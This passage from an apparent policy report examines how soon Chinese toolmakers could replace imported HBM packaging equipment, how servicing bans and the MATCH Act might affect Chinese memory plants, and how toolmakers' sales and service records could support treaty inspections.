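The other difficulty is that the United States imposes these controls without China's agreement, so Chinese companies have no reason to volunteer information that could lead to a license refusal. American officials can't inspect a Chinese plant unless China lets them in. The records help Washington estimate what China can make, but they give Beijing no way to check production in the United States, South Korea or Taiwan, where most accelerators and their memory come from. A treaty could reuse the definitions, stack counts and installation reports, but manufacturers on both sides would have to file the counts and reports with a body that both governments trusted.

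## Chinese replacements for imported packaging tools

Foreign toolmakers' delivery lists don't include machines made in China. Once Chinese memory makers can buy domestic bonders in useful numbers, inspectors will need records from Chinese toolmakers as well as from Hanmi, Besi and SUSS. China offers the best available evidence of how soon domestic tools could replace imports, because its companies are trying to replace nearly every tool used to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They have made the most progress with etchers for through-silicon vias (TSVs) and much less with thermocompression (TC) bonders, which are the most useful tools for inspectors to track when estimating HBM output.

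### What Chinese toolmakers have sold

A new tool usually goes through four stages. The maker builds a prototype, a chip plant tries it on its own wafers, the plant orders more, and finally the plant relies on it to make products for sale. Announcements often don't distinguish clearly between these stages. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a summary of a Korean news report, says that Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing are using skills from earlier steps in chipmaking to move into packaging, and that much of their new equipment is still in early validation.

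AMEC and Naura, two of China's largest toolmakers, both sell machines for etching vias. Zakaria notes that CXMT's capacity for making vias rivals that of other large memory makers, and concludes that it probably no longer needs foreign tools for this step. The evidence is indirect, because CXMT also uses equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which all sell via-etching machines too. China also has a supplier for the next step, filling the vias with copper. TrendForce's *China's ACM Reportedly Lands Memory Giant Orders* (2025) reports that ACM Research sells a plating machine for this.

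The evidence is strongest for wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders. Piotech's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the toolmaker's annual report, reports revenue of 136 million yuan (about $19 million) from hybrid bonding equipment in 2025, up 42 percent. Several of the company's wafer-to-wafer machines passed customers' tests that year, and existing customers ordered more for production. The buyers make memory, processors and image sensors, so these sales are not evidence of HBM production.

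A memory maker that wanted to test dies before stacking them would need a die-to-wafer bonder instead. Piotech's was still in customer trials at the end of 2025, but Naura is further ahead. Naura launched the Qomola HPD30 in March 2026, after it had passed a customer's process tests, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026). Naura then reported batch orders in its half-year results, according to Yicai Global's *China's Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026).

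The start-up in that headline, Nuohe Jianwei, shows that a "repeat order" can mean little. Naura said that the start-up had received repeat orders for its hybrid bonders. But Nuohe Jianwei had not reached mass production, was still testing machines with customers and lost 29.9 million yuan in 2025. Its customers may only have ordered a second machine for trials.

TC bonders are at an earlier stage. In May 2025 TrendForce, relaying another source, described PrecisioNext's Loong series as China's only contender. The machines were unproven in mass production and supported only a few processes, such as bonding with film. Maxwell, which mainly makes solar cell equipment, has since delivered a TC bonder to a customer in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* relays a Korean report that Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision are developing tools to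 assemble HBM. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough* reports that a Chinese TC bonder has completed a first CoWoS packaging test, though much more is needed before it can be used in volume production.

Chinese grinders have reached customers in larger numbers. Hwatsing, which once made only polishing machines, is shipping a thinning machine for 300-millimetre wafers in volume, according to TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026). Maxwell also sells grinders, and its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (迈为股份, 2026), says that leading Chinese packaging companies use several of its packaging tools in stable production. But the claim refers to a list that includes saws, grinders and bonders, and it may not apply to all of them. The subsidiary that makes Maxwell's packaging and display tools had revenue of only 101 million yuan (about $15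 million) in the first half of 2026. It lost 62 million yuan and was still adjusting some of its main products at customers' plants. By comparison, DISCO shipped about $220 million worth of grinders in a single quarter.

There is less evidence of Chinese replacements for temporary bonders. SEMI's directory lists a Shanghai company, founded in 2023, that offers automatic temporary bonders and debonders, but the entry names no customers. Piotech may be developing an alternative to conventional temporary bonders. One of its machines joins a wafer to a silicon carrier without glue, and another later separates them with a laser that shines through the carrier. The bonding machine has passed a customer's tests, but Piotech only finished developing the laser machine in 2025. If plants adopted this method for HBM, a register of conventional temporary bonders would miss those plants.

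Piotech's sales figures can lag behind installations because the company records a sale only after the customer accepts the machine. It sold 250 machines of all kinds in 2025 but ended the year with 391 in inventory, most of which it had already shipped. An inspector who counted only completed sales could miss hundreds of machines already in customers' plants.

### Comparing specifications

Chinese and foreign makers publish few figures that can be compared directly. The best available are for hybrid bonding accuracy and via dimensions.

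| | Chinese tool | Imported tool or HBM requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer-to-wafer alignment | Piotech: "hundred-nanometre class" | Below 50 nm |
| Die-to-wafer placement | Piotech, in trials: "hundred-nanometre class" | Besi's bonders in the Kinex line: about 100 nm |
| Via width | AMEC TSV300E: down to 1 µm | HBM: 3 to 5 µm |
| Via depth | AMEC TSV300E: several hundred µm | HBM: less than 100 µm |

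Piotech's wording could mean errors of 100 nanometres or several hundred. The company says its older wafer-to-wafer machine matches foreign ones in accuracy, throughput and reliability in mass production, but gives no throughput figures. A newer model, still in trials, is supposed to be faster and more accurate.

AMEC's figures easily cover the dimensions that HBM needs, but they don't include the machine's maximum depth-to-width ratio. The machine probably can't make a hole 1 micrometre wide and several hundred deep, but HBM needs a ratio of only about 10 to 1. Zakaria cautions that Chinese specifications may be exaggerated and that the tools may be slower than foreign ones, which wouldn't show in the advertised dimensions.

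### Why a worse bonder can still make older memory

CXMT can make its current memory without the most advanced bonders. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that CXMT was producing second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016, and was skipping an intermediate generation to develop HBM3. Older stacks have fewer and thicker dies. The old 720-micrometre height limit allows an average of 80 micrometres per layer for a stack of eight memory dies and a base die, compared with 60 for today's twelve-die HBM4.

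Die bonding can also tolerate larger placement errors than the 0.8 micrometres that ASMPT achieves for sixteen-die stacks. If a hypothetical Chinese bonder missed by 3 micrometres, a solder bump would still cover about 85 percent of a pad 25 micrometres wide, and the molten solder would tend to pull the die toward the right position.

Shorter stacks are also less sensitive to failed bonds. If every bond must work, the share of good stacks is:

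| Chance that each bond works | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

A government that badly wanted memory might tolerate a 95 percent yield per layer for eight-die stacks, but at that yield more than half of sixteen-die stacks would fail.

Suppose a memory maker wants a million working eight-die stacks a year, enough for 125,000 accelerators before packaging losses. A good imported bonder makes 1,000 bonds an hour with a 99 percent success rate, while a domestic one makes 400 with a 95 percent success rate. Both run for 70 percent of the year.

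| | Imported bonders | Domestic bonders |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks started | 1.08 million | 1.51 million |
| Bonds needed | 8.7 million | 12.1 million |
| Bonders needed | 2 | 5 |
| Memory dies in failed stacks | 0.7 million | 4.1 million |

The three extra bonders would cost around $6 million at Hanmi's prices. The domestic bonders would waste another 3.4 million memory dies, or about 11,000 wafers at 300 usable dies each. At a hypothetical $10 a die, those dies would cost $34 million. Wasted memory is therefore the main cost of using a poor bonder, and a state short of DRAM might struggle to spare that memory.

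The bonder also has to suit the memory maker's process. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting SK hynix's mass-reflow method for HBM3, which is less demanding on the bonder. But the known processes for PrecisioNext's machine in 2025 were film-based, so the machine may have needed changes to suit CXMT.

CXMT would also need a moulding compound that suits its process. SK hynix developed its own over several years with Japan's NAMICS, under an exclusive deal. Some Chinese sources name Huahai Chengke as CXMT's supplier, but this is unconfirmed. Some experts expected CXMT's HBM3 yield to stay below 40 percent until late 2026, partly because of the change of method. Mujtaba (2026), in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM Roadblock*, reported that CXMT had delayed HBM3 to the second half of the year. Low output would therefore not necessarily mean that CXMT's bonders were poor.

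### CXMT's stock of imported equipment

According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT has probably acquired enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but will probably struggle after that to raise output or move to newer generations. The analyst Ray Wang wrote in *Export Controls and HBM* that many Chinese companies had bought extra equipment in the year before the December 2024 rules.

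The estimate covers chipmaking equipment in general, and the bonders could last longer than the rest. One forecast was that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Making that many working eight-die stacks would take 40 million bonds, even if only 40 percent of the stacks worked. At 500 bonds an hour, 13 bonders could do that in a year. CXMT could have bought several years' supply of bonders in one modest order. It can still buy more because US rules don't restrict most sales of TC bonders. Hanmi exhibited one in Shanghai in March 2026.

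As long as CXMT stacks its HBM on imported machines, its output is very weak evidence about Chinese bonders. It will become better evidence when CXMT needs more capacity than those machines can provide, or when they wear out. If HBM output kept growing in 2028 without new imports, domestic bonders would be one likely explanation, although good repairs could also keep the old machines running. Inspectors could find out much sooner whether CXMT was using domestic bonders if production records showed which machine bonded each stack.

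The stock of imported tools could help Chinese toolmakers by giving them time to improve their machines while CXMT keeps producing. It could also delay them, because a plant manager with a reliable Hanmi bonder has little reason to risk good memory dies on an untested machine, and a new toolmaker needs customers to find the faults in its design.

Another Chinese memory plant may provide an earlier test of domestic equipment. TrendForce relays a Reuters report that more than half of the equipment in one new plant may be Chinese, compared with the usual 15 to 30 percent. The report mentions tools for vertical stacking, but this seems to refer to 3D flash memory, in which a plant builds up the layers on a single wafer. Success there would be good evidence that Chinese etching and deposition tools work, but not that Chinese bonders can stack finished dies.

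### Imported parts in Chinese machines

A Chinese bonder can still depend on foreign parts. It needs a stage that positions a wafer or die to within a small fraction of a micrometre, and cameras and lenses that can measure distances that small. The head of a TC bonder must also heat and cool by a couple of hundred degrees in seconds without drifting out of alignment.

Piotech warns investors that it still buys some parts abroad and that trade restrictions could interrupt the supply. It does not identify the parts, and the warning covers both its deposition tools and its bonders. Purchased materials and components made up 95 percent of the cost of the machines it sold in 2025, so it depends heavily on its suppliers, whether Chinese or foreign. It buys important parts from more than one source and has spent 158 million of a planned 702 million yuan on developing key components. It says these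 components have largely passed toolmakers' tests. U-Precision's involvement in HBM tools is also relevant because the company specialises in precision stages.

A treaty could require suppliers of the best stages and bond heads to report their sales. But precision stages also go into inspection machines and other equipment, so many of the reported sales would be false alarms. Toolmakers can also stockpile parts, as CXMT stockpiled machines. And if foreign suppliers stopped selling the best parts, a Chinese toolmaker could probably still build a less accurate bonder that was good enough for eight-die stacks.

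Tools and parts are also of limited use without people who know how to run the process. SemiAnalysis attributes CXMT's progress in HBM largely to its engineers, who include Taiwanese and Korean recruits. Prosecutors in South Korea have brought charges against people who used to work at Samsung, alleging that they passed technology to the Chinese company.

### Estimated replacement times

The table gives rough judgments of how long China would need to obtain useful numbers of substitute tools if foreign suppliers stopped selling to it now. These judgments assume that Chinese toolmakers can still get the parts they need.

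| Tool | Furthest stage with public evidence | Estimated replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Via etchers | Volume use, inferred from CXMT's capacity | Less than 1 year |
| Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Volume use | About 1 year |
| Grinders | Volume shipments | 1 to 2 years |
| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Batch orders | 1 to 3 years |
| TC bonders for stacks of eight | Delivered to customers | 1 to 3 years |
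| TC bonders for HBM4 | No public evidence | 3 to 5 years |
| Temporary bonders | Offered for sale | 2 to 4 years |
| EUV lithography machines | No commercially viable machine | Probably well after 2030 |

Piotech began work on bonding equipment in 2018, and its wafer-to-wafer machine was in growing volume use by 2025. Hanwha signed its first contract with SK hynix about five years after starting work on a TC bonder. These cases suggest that a new bonder typically takes five to seven years, but Chinese companies have already done part of that work. The estimate for HBM4 bonders is longer because the dies are thinner and the stacks taller, and because CXMT has not yet made a product on which to test such a machine.

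The estimate for temporary bonders is the weakest. Chinese companies may have sold more of these machines than they have announced, and the release layers could take longer to develop than the machines.

EUV machines are much harder to replace. TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026) reports that China has no alternative to ASML's EUV machines and that substitutes for deep ultraviolet machines are limited worldwide. By comparison, Piotech had spent about 204 million yuan ($29 million) on its project for bonders and related tools by the end of 2025, roughly a fifth of the price of one of the cheaper EUV machines.

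Even if Chinese memory makers replaced every imported packaging tool, their lack of EUV lithography could still limit them. Zakaria expects CXMT to make the DRAM generation used in HBM4 without EUV, as Micron did, but to struggle with the next generation. CXMT would have trouble with base dies sooner, because SMIC can't make the most advanced kind with good yields. In the 2030s, China might therefore have plenty of domestic bonders but still produce slower memory than its rivals.

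### Do export controls speed up replacement?

Some analysts think export controls stimulate China's toolmaking industry. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that analysts see denser chip stacking as one of the few ways China can still narrow the performance gap, because controls limit its access to tools for making smaller transistors. Huawei has promoted this approach as its "Tau scaling law". Controls on lithography could therefore increase demand for Chinese bonders, even though bonders remain mostly uncontrolled.

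The opposing view is that China would have developed these tools even without export controls. Its 2015 industrial plan already called for domestic lithography machines, and Piotech began its bonding work four years before the broad US controls of October 2022. Piotech has also taken part in 16 major national research projects. Chinese companies are now developing TC and hybrid bonders that they can still buy abroad, so they evidently don't need a ban on a tool to start working on a replacement.

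Demand from the AI industry complicates both arguments. Wang attributes China's lag in HBM more to underinvestment than to export controls. Samsung broke up its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small, and CXMT probably ignored HBM for the same reason. Chinese companies might have rushed to make HBM tools after the AI boom began, even without controls or subsidies.

周 and 李 (2026) calculate that domestic companies' share of China's chip-equipment market rose from 13 percent in 2017 to 20 percent in 2024, an average of one percentage point a year, and forecast 22 percent for 2025. These industry-wide figures don't show how much, if at all, the 2022 controls contributed. To detect an effect, researchers would need the share for each year and each kind of tool. If the controls mattered most, the share should have risen faster for restricted via etchers than for unrestricted bonders.

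Piotech's accounts suggest that direct grants have become less important. Its one-off government grants fell from 329 million yuan in 2023 to 118 million in 2025, while its revenue more than doubled to 6.5 billion yuan. But the state can also help toolmakers by encouraging chip plants to buy Chinese equipment, and 周 and 李 expect policy and a new round of state investment to push plants to buy more of it. Foreign restrictions give the plants a commercial reason to do so, since they are less likely to stop deliveries from a supplier in Shenyang than from one in California.

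In CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, William Reinsch writes that the 2022 export controls did not change China's policy of developing its own chip technology but "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. This seems the most plausible reading, although nobody has measured the acceleration. If it is right, lifting export controls as part of a treaty might slow the switch to Chinese tools but would not stop it. The treaty would therefore need to require Naura, Piotech, Maxwell and PrecisioNext to report their deliveries from its first day, while they still have few machines to declare.

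## Maintenance, spare parts and the governments behind the toolmakers

A plant that buys a foreign bonder usually still needs the manufacturer for parts, repairs and help with new products. This could help inspectors, because the manufacturer's engineers see the machine long after the sale. It could also tempt governments to withhold service as a sanction. Both depend on how long a plant could run without the manufacturer's support.

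### What keeps a bonder running

A thermocompression (TC) bonder needs regular calibration because heat shifts its cameras, stage and head relative to one another. A 100-millimetre steel part grows by about 1.2 micrometres per degree Celsius, which is more than the 0.8-micrometre accuracy that ASMPT achieves for sixteen-die stacks. Technicians also have to check the head's force and tilt. A tilt of a hundredth of a degree leaves one side of an HBM4 die about 2 micrometres higher than the other, which can spoil some joints.

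The head wears out because it heats and cools by a couple of hundred degrees for every die. Its nozzle, the flat tip that holds the die by suction, collects scratches and residue, and a die of a different size may need a different nozzle. If a heater lasts 2 million bonds, a bonder making 1,000 bonds an hour for 70 percent of the year would use about three a year. Nine spares would last three years and take up very little room.

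A plant most needs the toolmaker's help with software and recipes when its product changes. A recipe is the set of temperatures, forces and times for one kind of stack. A plant can repeat a working recipe without help and can usually keep running old software. Thinner dies or a new underfill need a new recipe, and the toolmaker's engineers may already have solved similar problems for other customers.

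A lithography scanner needs more constant attention than a bonder. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip plants to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Deep ultraviolet scanners get their light from excimer lasers, which ASML's engineers replace when they wear out. The lasers come from a few authorised suppliers, such as Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer. A bonder probably has no part that both wears out regularly and is as hard to copy as these lasers.

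Toolmakers have little reason to disclose how long their machines would last without their support, so any estimate is rough. Some experts think the most advanced foreign tools in Chinese plants, including scanners, would stop working within a year. For a bonder making a familiar product, one to three years seems a reasonable guess, or longer with a good stock of parts.

A plant with many bonders would also lose capacity gradually. If it stripped a fifth of its remaining machines for parts each year, 50 bonders would fall to 40 after one year and about 26 after three. If some bonders had been idle at the start, output might not fall in the first year.

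### Six weeks without Hanmi's engineers

A commercial dispute in South Korea provided a partial test in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Establishes Dedicated A/S Team for SK Hynix* describes a service team of more than 40 people with 25 vehicles in 2024. By April 2025 Hanmi had about 60 engineers at SK hynix, which had ordered roughly 120 to 150 of its bonders since mid-2023. That is one engineer for every two or three bonders, although the engineers may also have looked after other equipment Hanmi supplied.

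In March 2025 SK hynix ordered 12 bonders from Hanwha. The following month, DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers* reported that Hanmi had withdrawn all its service engineers from SK hynix's factories, and called the move unprecedented for the industry. Wang relays one account that all the engineers had left the HBM line at Icheon and another that Hanmi had begun to withdraw them. Hanmi also started charging for maintenance that had been free.

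SK hynix placed new orders with both Hanmi and Hanwha in May. Hanmi's was worth $30.7 million, enough for about 14 bonders at 3 billion won each. On 28 May, Tsai and Wang reported that Hanmi had confirmed its engineers' return (*Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order*). The engineers' departure was first reported on 18 April, so they were away for about six weeks.

SK hynix's production doesn't seem to have suffered much. DIGITIMES reported that the company had record results for April to June and sold more twelve-die HBM3E. A 40-day stoppage of Hanmi's bonders would have taken up 44 percent of the quarter's working time, which would have been hard to reconcile with rising sales. Smaller losses are possible, because SK hynix could have drawn on stock, and some of the stacks it sold that quarter had gone through the bonders before the engineers left.

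SK hynix also had advantages that a sanctioned plant might lack. It was making an established product and had ASMPT bonders that it credited with helping twelve-die production. Reports of the dispute mention engineers and prices but no cut in spare parts. A plant can postpone some maintenance for six weeks, especially if it expects the engineers to come back. The episode is fairly good evidence that an experienced memory maker can manage for several weeks without the toolmaker's staff on site, but we can infer little from it about a year without staff or parts.

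Hanmi expanded its service after the dispute. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Silver Phoenix' TC Bonder Team Dedicated to HBM4 Production* describes a team of more than 50 specialists, formed in June 2025 to maintain and optimise Hanmi's new HBM4 bonder. The newspaper's *Hanmi Semiconductor Opens Cheongju Office* reports that Hanmi opened offices near SK hynix's Icheon plant in 2025 and its Cheongju plant in February 2026. The expansion is partly marketing, but it fits the idea that memory makers need the most help when they introduce a new generation of memory.

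### The reported halt of sales to China

While Hanmi's engineers were away from SK hynix, the Chinese outlet EE Times China claimed that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping TC bonders, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025). The outlet predicted that a halt would sharply slow the growth of China's HBM capacity and could raise wafer costs by nearly 30 percent because of lower yields.

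TrendForce treated the halt as unconfirmed, and its article includes no statement from Hanmi. Less than three weeks earlier, the Korean press had reported rising orders from Chinese memory makers. Both reports could be true if Chinese companies ordered early because they expected restrictions.

Hanmi's later behaviour doesn't settle the question. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* reported that in March 2026 the company introduced a bonder for joining processors and memory at a Shanghai trade fair. Hanmi was evidently still looking for customers there, but it could have been selling these machines while withholding the ones for stacking HBM.

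Stopping all such trade would be expensive for South Korea. TrendForce cites a Nikkei Asia report that Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 42.4 percent to $1.4 billion in 2024. About half went to Chinese memory companies and the rest to Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China. Chinese chipmakers were also showing interest in SEMES, another Korean supplier, so a halt by Hanmi alone might have moved some orders there. If the Korean government had required companies to report every bonder they exported, it could have found out within weeks whether Hanmi had stopped shipping.

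### Would a servicing ban stop Chinese plants?

The MATCH Act, which its sponsors are trying to attach to the annual US defence bill, would restrict servicing as well as sales. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines servicing very broadly. It covers:

- installation, calibration, testing and repair
- software and firmware updates
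- training and advice on maintenance
- process adjustments and help in adapting a machine to a customer's needs.

The definition of servicing includes remote help, such as a Hanmi engineer in Korea talking a CXMT technician through a fault by video call. At the plants the draft covers, this help would need an American or allied licence, which officials would normally refuse.

The ban would also apply to bonders that the draft's tool lists don't name, because at a covered plant it applies to any item the United States can bring under its export rules, which means almost any modern machine. CXMT's plants are covered, and a packaging contractor with a joint development or technology agreement with CXMT or Huawei probably would be too.

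ChinaTalk sets out arguments for and against a ban. Supporters point out that American toolmakers already can't service equipment in China's advanced plants, while Dutch and Japanese companies can. Experts who expect the plants to stop within a year think that without the makers' engineers and parts, each machine would eventually break down and stay broken.

According to ChinaTalk, the plants probably would not stop suddenly. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and toolmakers commonly use local subcontractors. If the toolmakers left, these workers would still be there, and chip plants could offer them higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace, though Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources for scanners, and unauthorised companies already sell copies of many parts. It is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers under the ban.

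Experience with American tools supports the more cautious view. SMIC and CXMT both use American equipment and have kept making chips since Washington restricted its servicing in 2022. They may have received some help under licence or bought parts through intermediaries, so the evidence is imperfect, but it suggests that a complete stop within a year is unlikely for etchers and deposition tools.

The case for a ban is strongest for scanners, because ChinaTalk sees no clear Chinese replacement if ASML's machines fail. That gap may be closing. In August the Office of Senator Banks (2026) relayed a report by The Information that an unnamed Chinese company had begun manufacturing an immersion machine, though the first machines might be too few or too unreliable to replace ASML's.

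A servicing ban would probably affect bonders less than scanners. Machine shops could copy nozzles, and makers of other bonding equipment could probably develop heaters. CXMT would have more trouble adapting foreign bonders to HBM3 or HBM4 without their makers' help. It would probably have lower yields and move more slowly to new generations, while continuing to produce older HBM.

### Governments that could require reports

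Under a treaty, toolmakers could be asked to volunteer their sales and service records, but a government can compel companies in its territory to provide them. A fairly small number of governments have jurisdiction over the main suppliers of packaging tools.

| Government | Main toolmakers | Relevant equipment |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Hanmi, SEMES, Hanwha | TC bonders |
| Netherlands | Besi | Hybrid and TC bonders |
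| Singapore and Hong Kong | ASMPT | TC and hybrid bonders |
| Japan | Yamaha Robotics, Tokyo Electron, DISCO | TC bonders, temporary bonders, via etchers, grinders |
| Austria | EV Group | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders, temporary bonders |
| Germany | SUSS | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders, temporary bonders |
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Via etchers, deposition and plating tools |

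South Korea, Singapore and Japan could create most of a TC bonder register without waiting for the others. The Netherlands, Austria and Germany could use a common EU rule for their companies.

ASMPT is an awkward case because it is headquartered in Singapore but listed on the stock market in Hong Kong. Singapore is better placed to demand records of individual machines, while Hong Kong's listing rules mainly require disclosures for investors. The MATCH Act draft counts Hong Kong as part of China, so American officials would have reason to care which records ASMPT keeps there. The Dutch toolmaker ASM International owned about a quarter of ASMPT in 2025, but a minority shareholding doesn't give the Dutch government authority over ASMPT's sales.

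Applied Materials, an American company, bought 9 percent of Besi in 2025 and is now raising its stake to about 20 percent. Besi also attracted takeover interest in 2026. If an American company bought all of Besi, the US government could pressure the new parent, but the Dutch government would still control exports from the Netherlands. A treaty should therefore attach the duty to report to each machine and its maker, so that the duty survives a change of owner.

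Samsung owns SEMES, so when SEMES sells it a bonder, the buyer's and seller's records both come from the same corporate group. Inspectors can't compare the records of two separate companies, as they can when Hanmi sells a bonder to Micron. They would need to check more of the SEMES machines in person, or trace important parts back to outside suppliers.

Service records can also be held outside the toolmaker's home country. According to TrendForce, Micron was reportedly preparing in 2025 to package HBM in Singapore and produce it in the United States, Japan and Taiwan. EMSNow's *HANMI Semiconductor Expands Presence in U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* reports that Hanmi has since set up an American subsidiary to support customers there. The Korean government would need to require records from Hanmi's foreign subsidiaries as well as its head office.

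Governments may accept a reporting requirement more readily than a ban. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, which links to the official letters, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that he opposes the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders because each country should be responsible for its own export controls. A reporting rule under Dutch law would avoid that objection and wouldn't directly reduce Besi's sales, though some customers might choose a supplier that kept their purchases secret.

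### What service records could tell an inspector

Purchase records show where a bonder went when it was new, while service records could show where it is several years later and how much it has been used.

| Record | What it could show | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Address and serial number | The machine is where the owner declared it | Move it between visits |
| Count of completed bonds | Work done since the last visit | Reset the counter or replace the controller |
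| Replacement parts | Approximate use | Stockpile parts or buy copies |
| New recipes and upgrades | A change of product or a faster machine | Do the work without the toolmaker |

Suppose an owner declares a bonder idle, but its counter rises from 4.1 million bonds in January to 5.6 million in July. The extra 1.5 million bonds are enough for 125,000 stacks of twelve dies, or about 15,600 accelerators with eight stacks each, before losses. The owner might have been testing the machine or making other products, but an inspector would have good reason to ask what the bonds were for.

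Spare parts give a less precise estimate. If a heater lasts 2 million bonds, 30 heaters are enough for 60 million bonds, which could stack the memory for 625,000 accelerators before losses. If a heater's life could be anywhere from 1 million to 4 million bonds, the estimate ranges from about 312,000 to 1.25 million accelerators. The plant might also have stored some of the heaters instead of using them. A toolmaker could reduce that uncertainty by asking for each worn heater back before sending a new one.

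If a plant that has called in the maker's engineers every month suddenly stops, it may have idled the machine, sold it or started maintaining it independently. Each would be a reason to inspect the plant. A secret plant that had never used the maker's service would not appear in the service records, so these records work best for machines already in the register.

Memory makers would object to sharing recipes, yields and output with a foreign body, but inspectors wouldn't need most of this information. The toolmaker could report the serial number, location, date and bond count, and keep the recipe confidential. It would also be better for inspectors to make any accusations, because plants may stop inviting the toolmaker's engineers if they regard them as spies.

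### Why cutting off service can end access

The threat of withdrawing service gives a government leverage mainly while the plant still values that service. Once the toolmaker leaves, the plant has to train its own technicians, find other parts or change suppliers. If it succeeds, the government can't make the same threat again.

SK hynix's reaction to Hanmi's withdrawal is a mild example. Within about ten days of the first report that Hanmi had withdrawn its engineers, TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) relayed a story that SK hynix was reviewing alternatives to all of Hanmi's equipment. SK hynix had already bought from two rivals, and industry sources pointed to its future need for hybrid bonders, so the withdrawal was not the only reason. But it probably made SK hynix more wary of relying on one supplier. By the end of the year, ASMPT had supplied about half the bonders in use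 for HBM4.

A state under sanctions would have an even stronger reason to become independent of the toolmakers, and inspectors would lose information as it did. Suppose toolmakers stopped servicing ten bonders whose counters they used to read. In the central case, each bonder can stack the memory for about 51,000 accelerators a year, so after a year without readings, the ten machines might have supported anywhere from zero to about 510,000 accelerators. The ban would probably have reduced their output, but nobody outside the plant would know by how much.

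Negotiators could instead make parts, repairs and software updates conditional on inspectors being able to read the machines' counters and confirm where the machines are. If an owner refused, the toolmaker could delay upgrades first, then new parts, and withdraw routine maintenance only after a serious violation. This would work best for owners that want to make newer HBM, because they need the most help. An owner content to make older stacks on a few bonders with plenty of spare parts could refuse the inspectors and keep working.
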